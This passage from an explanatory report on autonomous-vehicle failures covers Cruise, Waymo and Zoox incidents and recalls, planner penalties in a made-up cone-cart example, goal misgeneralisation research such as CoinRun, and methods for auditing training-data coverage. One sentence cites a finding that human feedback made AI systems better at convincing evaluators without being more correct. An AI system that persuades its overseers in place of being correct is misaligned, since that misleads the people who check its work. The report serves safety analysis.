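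Koopman disputes that, citing Exponent's finding that the robotaxi would have missed her entirely if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. A rough calculation supports this. At 18.4 mph, a car needs about 4 metres to stop under very hard braking, so the software had about a third of a second to react, but it took just over half a second to send the braking command. A human driver could not have reacted in a third of a second, so Cruise's claim may be fair by human standards but not by what the machine could do.

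The software had also predicted earlier that the paths of the Nissan and the woman could meet, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. The robotaxi had already sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a trained model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. That prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to respond when she ended up back in it. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

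After the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. It eventually braked because its software detected something in the road ahead, though it didn't recognize that this was the woman.

The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, the software used the objects it had tracked just beforehand to work out what had hit the robotaxi and where. The woman was by then so close to the front of the robotaxi that the vehicle's body hid much of her from the lidar. The software got her position wrong and concluded that the impact had come from the side. Its response to a side impact was to pull over to the edge of the road. If it had classified the collision correctly, the robotaxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

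An error in the robotaxi's map also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its software did not recognise this and looked for somewhere to pull over. The vehicle moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, and was already moving when remote staff connected, within about 5 seconds of the impact.

Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor bump, since a stationary car can cause another crash. The industry calls this reaching a "minimal risk condition". Koopman suggests that Cruise may also have wanted to avoid blocking traffic, because the city had repeatedly criticised it for stranded robotaxis. As with the cone cart, the software applied the wrong label and then took an action that suited it.

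The robotaxi's sensors picked up some of the evidence that should have made it stop. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them. It gave up the manoeuvre only because one wheel spun against her body. Without that slip, the manoeuvre might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would have checked before driving on.

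Exponent found no hardware or software faults. Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that every part worked as its designers intended but the design could not cope with the situation. He does not say whether the part that classified the collision was a trained model, so more training data might not have fixed the problem. He also warns that the published reports are partly redacted and that readers should expect them to show Cruise in the best possible light. That caution seems reasonable, because more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with regulators the next day, but Cruise did not point it out to the regulators. It relied on a video, which connection problems disrupted in some of the meetings.

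Other companies have had trouble with the moments after a collision. In San Francisco in May 2025, a person on an electric scooter hit a stationary robotaxi belonging to Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, though it did not touch the person. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) gives the cause as a failure to detect people lying in certain places right next to a vehicle that is stationary or barely moving. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Manufacturers write these recall reports and the agency publishes them.)

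### Two recalls with no stated cause

A recall report has separate fields for the defect (what the vehicle may do wrong) and its cause. In both of the 2026 reports below, the manufacturer left the cause field blank.

Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they might drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in two groups. In April, six robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes where construction was under way.

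According to the report, the Phoenix vehicles did not recognise the closure signs. The report attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first failure could have occurred even if the software identified the cones correctly, because it may still have driven between them to avoid another hazard. Waymo addressed both failures with new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the vehicle when it may be inside one. All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

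Nothing in the recall report supports the explanation that Waymo's failures came from a shortcut like the reliance on cones or warning signs in Fail2Drive. The report does not mention training data or describe the construction zones as unusual.

Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire on 20 June 2026. The fire was in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) reports that smoke hid the scene and firefighters had not yet put out cones. The empty robotaxi drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Emergency crews placed cones across two of the three lanes only after a remote worker had guided it back out. Nobody was hurt.

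Zoox describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. Zoox says it investigated the root cause but does not identify it in the report. It does say that the new software, installed by 15 July, improves an "existing capability" to detect and respond to smoke. Zoox had already done some work on smoke, then, and the recall does not show that smoke was absent from its training data. The sensors may not have detected enough through the smoke, or the software may have detected the smoke and given it too little weight. Zoox reports that it found no other event of this kind, so there is only one example to judge from.

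A week before Zoox announced its recall, the head of US vehicle safety warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026). Waymo's other recent recalls include one over flooded roads and one over stopped school buses.

### What would have revealed each failure earlier

The four cases differ in what was new and in which part of the system failed. The last column of the table is a judgement in hindsight, which investigators did not test.

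| Case | What was new | What failed | What would probably have revealed it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | A person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for | Labelling, path prediction, the rules for emergency braking, and supervision | Test-track runs with a dummy crossing away from a crosswalk, with engineers checking the labels and predicted paths |
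| Cruise, 2023 | A pedestrian thrown into the lane, then trapped under the car | Tracking, classification of the collision, the map, and the rule for pulling over | Simulated collisions in which the software loses track of a person near the car |
| Waymo, 2026 | Not stated | Recognition of closures, the priority given to other hazards, or both | Tests at planned closures, with other hazards nearby |
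| Zoox, 2026 | Heavy smoke hiding a fire scene with no cones, the first such event Zoox had found | Detection of smoke and the response to it; cause not stated | Tests with thick smoke across the road and no cones |

Uber's failure was probably the easiest to find, because the company already had the dummies, the closed course and operators who met jaywalkers on their routes. Its recordings would also have shown how often the software changed an object's label and how often people left their predicted paths.

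Waymo had warning from six events in Phoenix a month before the seven in the Bay Area, but the measures it took in between did not prevent the second group. In one group, the vehicles entered construction zones past signs on a ramp, and in the other, they entered between cones on the freeway, so a test that repeated only the Phoenix events could have missed the later problem.

Testers could have checked for the failure in the Cruise crash, even though that crash seems the hardest to anticipate. They could have started a test just after a collision, with a person somewhere near the car whose position it could not reliably track, and checked whether the car stayed still. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a chain of events an "insane hypothetical", but this test did not require anyone to imagine the Nissan, the oncoming traffic or the woman's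 path through the air.

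## When does the fault lie in the objective rather than in recognition?

Waymo's report on the construction zones left open whether its robotaxis had failed to recognise a zone or had given something else priority over it. Engineers need to know which fault occurred to repair the software, because a better classifier won't correct a planner's priorities. The cone cart example can illustrate both faults with a few made-up penalties.

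### What the planner pays for

Suppose something is standing ahead of the cart in a passage too narrow to steer around it. The cart can drive on and hit it, or brake hard. The developers have added a third label, "person", and set the planner's penalties at 10 for hitting a cone, 15 for braking hard (which throws tools off the cart), and 100,000 for hitting a person.

The planner multiplies each possible cost by its probability and adds the results. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to "person", and let "cone" have the rest. Driving on then costs

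10 × (1 − p) + 100,000 × p = 10 + 99,990p.

The penalty for braking is 15 whatever is ahead. The cart therefore brakes only if 99,990p is more than 5, that is, when p exceeds about 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

| Probability given to "person" | Cost of driving on | Cost of braking | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5,009.50 | 15 | brakes |
| 0.0001 | 20.00 | 15 | brakes |
| 0.00001 | 11.00 | 15 | drives on |

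At p = 0.05 the classifier is 95% sure that the person is a cone, but the cart still brakes, so sensible penalties can make up for a badly wrong label. They fail at p = 0.00001, and classifiers often produce probabilities that small because training keeps pushing their raw scores apart. The cart stops braking once the raw score for "cone" is 9.9 above the score for "person". Making the penalty for hitting a person ten times as large only raises that limit to 12.2. If the gap is 20, p is about 2 in a billion, and the penalty would have to exceed 2.4 billion before the cart braked.

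If the developers forgot to set a penalty for hitting people, the expected penalty for driving on would be 10 × (1 − p), which falls as p rises. With a perfect classifier, the penalty for driving into a person would be 0. If people had the same penalty as cones, the expected penalty would be 10 at every value of p. In both cases driving on has a lower penalty than braking, so better recognition can't prevent the collision.

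Training and testing on cones and clear road could not have exposed either fault. Every image without a person trains the model to lower p, and a classifier that gives real people 0.05 gets the same test score as one that gives them 0.00001. The two planners also produce recorded runs that look the same. For a real cone with p = 0.00001, the total penalty for driving on is 11.00 if the planner includes the penalty for hitting a person and 9.9999 if it doesn't. Both are below 15, so both carts drive on.

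*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general proof of this kind. The proof concerns two objectives that have the same best policies in every training situation but call for very different behaviour elsewhere. If a training procedure may return any capable agent that does well in training, it may return one that pursues the wrong objective. The proof does not estimate how often this happens.

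### Three faults that look the same from outside

The planner's objective is at fault because it has no term for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification, meaning that the goal developers give a system is an imperfect proxy for the one they intended. In reinforcement learning, the usual name is reward misspecification.

A planner with all three prices that receives p = 0.00001 for a person has a good objective and bad recognition.

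A machine can also fail when its objective is right and its recognition is good enough. Training may have left it pursuing a different goal, one that coincided with the objective in every training example. This is called goal misgeneralisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts it with capability misgeneralisation, where a machine acts incompetently in a new situation. A machine with a misgeneralised goal is still skilful, which can make it more dangerous.

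*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) gives the best-known demonstration. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and none for anything else, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the researchers put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

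*CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. In the altered levels, this agent collected the coin 59.13% of the time. A program that only moved right, jumping up or dropping down at random, collected it 55.50% of the time, which suggests that much of the agent's score came from coins that lay in its way. The other 3.63 percentage points may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

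Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, placing the coin randomly in a larger share of levels each time, and the agents ignored it less and less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to train agents that went for the coin wherever it was. A little variety can help a lot if it separates the intended goal from its stand-in, but developers have to think of introducing that variety.

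### What later experiments added

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out how rare the situations that reveal a wrong objective must be before training can miss them. If one training run in 10,000 contains a person, and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and 1, a policy that ignores people but is otherwise perfect loses at most 0.0001 on average. No real training procedure finds the exact optimum, and one that stops within 0.001 of it could produce this policy.

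Their remedy is to train the policy on the situations where its regret is largest, rather than averaging over all situations. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a situation and the reward the policy earned. During training, a second program searches for these high-regret situations and feeds them to the policy. If the policy ignores people, the program will keep choosing scenes with people in them. The researchers proved that a policy whose worst regret is close to the minimum cannot misgeneralise in any situation the simulator can produce. In simple grid mazes, current versions of the method resisted misgeneralisation better than ordinary random training did, though they still sometimes failed.

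As the researchers state, the method assumes a simulator that can produce the situations that reveal the failure, and a reward that is correct in those situations. The cone cart has neither. Its yard simulator contains no people, so the second program cannot find situations involving them. Its reward has no penalty for hitting people, so even if they were added, ignoring them would cause no regret and the second program would still not find the failure.

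Goals can also depend on the order of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. They trained 12 agents on one goal object and the other 96 on one goal object followed by another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 trials for each of 276 different pairs.

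Training had not specified what the agents should do there, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. For about 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features absent from the second goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new features.

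These toy mazes are very different from a vehicle, but a developer who adds a round of training to close a gap is also training in stages. The old preference may remain afterwards, and a test on the new examples alone would not reveal it.

### How to tell the faults apart

An engineer can separate the three faults with two tests. The first bypasses recognition and gives the planner the true label by setting p to 1. The second uses the written objective to score the run in which the cart hit a person and another in which it brakes.

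| Fault | With the true label, the cart | Under the written objective, the cheaper run is |
|---|---|---|
| The objective omits or misprices people | still drives on | hitting the person |
| Good objective, wrong recognition | brakes | braking |
| Goal misgeneralisation | still drives on | braking |

If the result points to goal misgeneralisation, the engineer next separates the intended goal from its suspected stand-in, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, and watches which one the machine follows.

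PlanT 2.0 was in effect given the first test, because it received the true position of every object and still hit the warning sign.

Language models can be checked in a similar way. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four of them 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a more urgent finding such as a collapsed lung. When asked to report everything significant, the models mentioned the urgent finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it only 8% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. Since they could report the urgent finding, they left it out because of the task. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, perhaps because the hazards were more obvious.

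This single-author preprint uses language models as judges and written scenes instead of camera images, so it provides little evidence of how often a vehicle would overlook something. The design is still useful because if a model reports a hazard under an open instruction but omits it under a narrow one, better recognition would not fix the omission.

### Where the distinction breaks down

The cart's decision depends on p multiplied by the penalty for hitting a person. At p = 0.00001 the cart drives on, and it would brake if either number were a little more than five times as large. Someone who sees only the collision cannot tell whether the classifier underestimated the chance of a person or the developers set the penalty too low. They have to look at p, and an end-to-end model may have no such number, because it may not separate identifying an object from judging how much it matters.

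Goal misgeneralisation can also be hard to distinguish from incompetence. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that must cross a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The goal and lava never moved during training. Because the agent's policy is a decision tree, the researchers could read its rules and see before any test that it had learned only that layout. When they moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. The work presents this as goal misgeneralisation, although the stuck agent was not competently pursuing any goal.

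The faults can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. Developers may write an imperfect objective, and the model may then learn something different from what they wrote. Repairing only one fault can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a planner that predicts the results of its actions and chooses among them with a biased idea of what is good. It pursues the wrong goal more effectively when its predictions are more accurate.

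### What copying leaves out

Imitation learning trains a model only to act like an expert, with no separate penalty for hitting a cone or a person. The usual measures of similarity to the expert ignore consequences, so a five-degree steering error counts the same in an empty yard as beside a pedestrian.

Suppose a recording contains 10,000 moments, in one of which the operator brakes fully for a person. Braking runs from 0 to 1, and the copying error is the average squared difference between the model's braking and the operator's. One model copies the operator perfectly except that it never brakes for the person. Its error is 1/10,000, or 0.0001. Another model brakes for the person but is off by 0.02 at every moment, which nobody riding on the cart would notice. Its error is 0.0004, so it scores four times worse than the model that runs the person over.

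The operator braked because hitting a person would have been terrible, but the recording contains only the position of the pedal. Developers can restore some of the reason by giving that moment more weight. If it counts 1,000 times, the errors become 0.1 and 0.00044, and the safer model has by far the lower error. To choose the weight, developers must still decide how bad hitting a person is compared with other errors, even though the model learns by imitation. Weighting also works only if someone walked in front of the operator during the recording.

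Recordings of good drivers also leave out the worst outcomes, such as the crashes missing from PlanT 2.0's training data.

### Robotaxis that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke this rule in Atlanta and Austin. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a bus and past its extended stop arm, close to children getting off.

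Waymo's first explanation was that the vehicle had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign "were not visible", according to a spokesperson's statement in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*.

Waymo described a different problem when it recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the vehicles were stopping or had stopped for the bus, but some then moved off because the software determined that they might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of such vehicles, and this feature had caused no trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions.

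The failure therefore needed both a wrong prediction and a wrong order of priorities. The software wrongly predicted that the vehicle was in the way, and it ranked getting out of the way above staying put for a school bus. That ranking could do no harm without the wrong prediction, much as the cart's missing penalty does no harm until a person turns up, so a test of the old release might not have revealed it.

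Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed new software in which the goal of clearing the road can no longer override the requirement to stay stopped. This seems a better fix than correcting the prediction alone, since some later prediction will also be wrong.

The violations continued. A spokesperson for the Austin school district told CBS News that the 20th citation came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 incidents by late January.

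At least one of the later incidents had another cause. On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The robotaxi's priorities may have been correct, since it stopped and requested help before the worker made the recognition error.

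In November 2026 NHTSA announced an investigation into whether a Waymo recall had worked. The investigation, called a recall query, covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

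Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, and nearly a year has passed since, so most incidents could fall after the repair even if the rate had dropped sharply. Waymo's claim is about citations, and a robotaxi can pass a bus without getting one, as happened in the first event in the company's recall report, on 22 September 2025. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Comparing violations per thousand encounters with stopped buses before and after the repair would be much more informative. NHTSA intends to identify what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

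### A robotaxi that saw the water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, but still drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), is that a vehicle on a faster road "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water.

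Waymo did not state the cause, so the fault could lie in the objective or in recognition. The vehicle detected the hazard but responded too weakly, which suggests a bad objective. However, the word "potentially" in Waymo's description of the water allows another explanation. The software may have assigned too low a probability to the water being too deep, and slowing down may have been the right choice given that estimate. To distinguish the two explanations, an engineer would need the recorded probability or a test in which the software receives the true depth.

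On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the vehicles respond to water. How well the restriction works depends on the forecasts and maps. In May the company paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall.

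### Repairing the objective

Reordering priorities is the least drastic repair, but Waymo's construction-zone recall shows that it may not be enough. After the June 2026 repair, Waymo's robotaxis had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California barred the robotaxis from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles before a final remedy was ready.

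A hard constraint is stricter than a priority because it forbids an action outright, such as moving while a school bus has its stop arm out. No gain in progress or courtesy can outweigh it, so a badly chosen weight can't make the action acceptable. But the constraint applies only while the software registers the stop arm as out, so a remote worker's "No" would have lifted it in Austin. Waymo's other November recall involved a similar weakness. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a robotaxi was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. A rule about obeying an officer must be paired with one for when the vehicle loses sight of the officer.

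Developers can also penalize hitting any solid object, whatever its label. If the penalty is 1,000, the cart brakes for cones and people alike, and p no longer affects its decision. It then incurs 15 points for every cone instead of 10. Under the developers' own penalties, the extra 5 points per cone are justified if more than 1 in 20,000 of the objects labeled "cone" is really a person. This threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to how often the label is wrong in the yard. The developers can check that directly, so they no longer have to rely on the classifier's own confidence.

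A cost function that ignores labels would probably have helped the cart more than it would have helped Waymo, whose robotaxis had to identify the hazard to respond correctly. A flooded lane has no solid object in it. A stopped school bus may not be in the robotaxi's path, and the danger comes from children who have not stepped out yet.

Stopping when uncertain can cover hazards that nobody listed, but it needs a warning that something is wrong. A classifier that assigns the label "person" a probability of 0.00001 when a person is present provides no such warning. When the machine does stop, someone has to decide what it does next. The robotaxi in Austin stopped, as advocates of this approach recommend, and received a wrong answer.

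Finally, developers can learn the penalties in the objective from people, by showing them pairs of runs, asking which is better, and fitting penalties that explain the answers. Unlike recordings of driving, this method can cover collisions without anyone getting hurt, because people can judge a drawing of one, but developers still have to think of showing it. People's judgements are also a proxy for good driving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing them that answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. What people do on the road can be an even worse guide. Five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January, and a model that inferred its penalties from that traffic would assign almost none to passing a stopped school bus.

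### When caution is the hazard

Braking for everything can also harm people. A car that stops without reason on a fast road may cause a crash behind it, and a fleet that stops all at once can block traffic across a city. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. If they had trapped an ambulance behind them, the harm from that delay would not have appeared in collision statistics.

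Developers have good reasons to limit caution, but the limits have also caused failures. Uber's car in Tempe held back emergency braking for a second because the company feared false alarms. Waymo's robotaxis drove past school buses because of a feature meant to keep them from getting in the way. Both measures addressed a real problem but also applied in situations where the car should have stopped.

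The conflict is milder at low speed, where stopping carries a smaller penalty. Suppose the cart approaches anything in its path at walking pace, so that the penalty for braking is 10.5 instead of 15. It now brakes whenever p exceeds 0.000005, a tenth of the old threshold, so it would stop for the person to whom the classifier gave 0.00001. At the old speed, the developers would have had to multiply the penalty for hitting a person by ten for the same effect. Slowing down makes every trip longer, but it leaves no vehicle stranded in the road.

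On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the vehicle detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, recognition worked very well, and any fault may lie in the objective. NHTSA is asking whether the robotaxi had been cautious enough beforehand, given that it was school drop-off time and children were about.

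Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop one travelling at just under 16 mph in the same distance. The speeds are rounded, and at a different speed the car and the child would have reached that spot at different moments. Still, driving a few miles per hour slower past the parked cars might have prevented the collision without the software recognising anything sooner.

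## How can gaps in the training data be found before deployment?

The cone cart's developers could find its main fault in a minute by standing a dummy in front of it, but only if they already suspected that fault. A real vehicle has far too many possible faults to test them all. Some methods for narrowing the search need only the training data, so developers can use them before training a model. Others need a trained model, a simulator or a vehicle on the road.

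### Counting what the data contain

A coverage audit starts from the operational design domain (ODD). Developers break it down into attributes such as light and weather, list the values each attribute can take, and count the training examples for each value and combination of values. The classification tree method is similar: it splits each input into classes and combines the classes into test cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reports that the automotive industry uses this method extensively, but argues that an ODD is too complex for tree-like structures alone. It also warns that nobody can list every driving situation.

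Suppose the cart's developers choose six attributes (light, weather, ground surface, background, distance to the object ahead, and type of object) with five values each. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, more than the 10,000 images they have.

Pairs of values are much easier to cover. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six attributes, and each choice has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, which makes 375 pairs. Each scene has a value for every attribute, so it covers 15 pairs. If no pair repeats, 25 scenes cover all 375.

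Such a set of scenes can be built by numbering each attribute's values from 0 to 4 and making one scene for each of the 25 combinations of two numbers, a and b, from that range. The scene's six attributes take the values a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, each replaced by its remainder after division by 5. The values of any two attributes determine a and b, so no two scenes can share the same values for the same two attributes.

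Developers who test this way assume that most faults need only one or two unusual conditions. The 25 scenes contain 500 of the 2,500 possible combinations of three values. If the cart fails only when it meets a fallen cone in the rain at dusk, the tests have a four in five chance of missing that combination.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of AI for aircraft to check pairs in this way. It also wants the data to be representative, meaning it follows the frequencies set for the ODD. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the frequencies before the combinations, because correcting the frequencies means adding data, which changes the combinations.

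Stefani and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the intended and actual frequencies of an attribute's values. The divergence is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all the values, where P is a value's intended share of the data and Q is its actual share. It is zero when the shares match. If the cart will spend half its working time in dusk but only a tenth of its images show dusk, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51. They suggest treating a divergence of 0.5 or more as a failure, but stress that their thresholds are guidance, not regulatory limits.

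They rejected the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance mentions, because its statistic grows with the number of examples, making it unsuitable for large datasets. If 51% of the images show dusk instead of the intended 50%, the statistic is 0.4 for 1,000 images and 40 for 100,000. The usual limit is 3.84, so the larger dataset fails because of a difference that hardly matters.

The divergence has a weakness of its own, which matters more for the cart. It can stay low even when the data contain no people, if people were meant to be rare. Suppose 1% of the scenes should contain a person and none do. The formula would give infinity, so Stefani and colleagues replace a share of zero with one in a million. The divergence is then only 0.08, which is in the range they call "good".

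Checking the combinations would reveal the gap only if "person" is on the list. If the five types of object are an upright cone, a fallen cone, stacked cones, a half-hidden cone and no object, the developers can cover all 375 pairs without photographing a person.

They can test the list against recordings from the yard. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures of coverage by De Gelder and colleagues: how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of scenario categories. A low value on the second is a sign that the catalogue is incomplete. For example, a recording of someone crossing the yard would fit none of the cart's categories.

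Engineers can also measure coverage without a list. A neural network can turn each image into an embedding, a set of numbers that places similar images close together. *Test-Time Coverage* (2026) uses the distance from test images to their nearest neighbours in the training data, along with the overall distance between the two sets. This method also requires images from the place where the machine will work. If the network's features respond mainly to the yard in the background, a picture of a person may still end up close to a picture of a cone.

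### Auditing the dangerous conditions first

A language model can suggest conditions that the developers forgot. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) asked GPT-5.5 Thinking which conditions make it dangerous to miss a pedestrian, then reviewed the answers and kept six, including night, glare and people partly hidden by vehicles. He weighted each condition, such as 0.23 for hidden people and 0.19 for night, and scored 1,000 street images by adding up the weights that applied to each. A small object detector missed at least one pedestrian in a dangerous condition in 98.5% of the 200 highest-scoring images, compared with 34.0% of 200 random images.

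This comparison makes the method look better than it is. A missed pedestrian counted only if the image met at least one of the six conditions, and 634 of the 1,000 images met none. A random sample could therefore score at most about 37%, even if the detector missed someone in every image. The detector missed a larger share of the pedestrians in the random sample (95.5%) than in the selected one (87.3%).

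The method can also select only from images that have already been collected. Only two of the 1,000 images showed night, and although the selection included both, two images provide very little evidence of how the detector performs in the dark. The tags for hidden, distant and crowded pedestrians also came from the detector under test. If the detector found no pedestrians in an image, the image got none of those tags. Hüger acknowledges that the tags and the detector can share weaknesses.

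His simplest proposal, and probably his most useful, is to report every result together with the conditions that the data cover too thinly. The cart's report would read "99.8% correct on cones and clear road in daylight; no images at dusk". If the language model had suggested people, the report would also include "no images of people".

### Leaving out a class on purpose

Developers can also create a gap deliberately by training the model without a class, such as pedestrians, and then testing it on images that contain that class. *Prior2Former* (2025) puts every validation image with a held-out class into a separate set, so developers can compare the model's performance with and without the unfamiliar objects. In one driving dataset, the held-out classes are motorcycles and bicycles.

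In *Towards Unsupervised Open World Semantic Segmentation*, Uhlemeyer, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2022) trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene, but left out the classes for pedestrians and riders. The network either gave people the same label as the background or labelled them as bicycles, motorcycles or cars.

This is the closest laboratory version of the cone cart, which labels a person either "clear" or "cone". In both cases, the model handles its known classes well and the surroundings are familiar, but people are missing from the classes it learned. The laboratory version has the advantage that researchers know the correct label for every pixel. However, Uhlemeyer and colleagues removed only the labels for people, so people still appeared in the training images. A stricter test would remove those images too.

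A larger experiment shows why developers should follow an unfamiliar object through to the detector's final output. In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 20 classes and tested it on 15,704 objects from other classes. The detector gave 67.3% of them a known label, and none of its candidate boxes fitted the rest. It labelled trucks as cars in 66% of cases. These figures include labels with very low confidence. Montoya and colleagues counted only boxes that passed a confidence threshold, which is one reason their shares of wrongly labelled objects were mostly lower.

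The researchers then gave the detector an extra label for anything outside the 20 classes. The share of unknown objects with only known labels fell from 67.3% to 0.4%, but only 0.52% of the unknown objects appeared in the final output. The detector keeps only the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, and boxes around empty background scored higher on the new label than boxes around unknown objects. Checking the labels alone would not have revealed this problem. When the researchers instead ranked the boxes by how well each seemed to fit an object of any kind, 43.5% of the unknown objects appeared in the final output.

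Labels alone also don't show which mistakes are dangerous. Developers therefore need to run the planner too and record what the machine does.

The cart's developers have no pictures of people to hold out, but they could photograph other objects missing from the training data, such as wheelbarrows, and test the existing model on them. If it labels wheelbarrows "cone" with high confidence, the developers learn that the cart has no safe response to unfamiliar objects in general, even if they never thought of people.

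The result for one class may not carry over to another. An older detector in the NEST comparison found 24.6% of unknown objects with one set of 20 known classes and 14.4% with a randomly chosen set. Holding out a class also means training a new model, which may treat unfamiliar objects differently from the one developers plan to release. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences between models that were identical except for their random seed, so it makes sense to repeat the test with several seeds.

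### Finding groups of errors behind a good average

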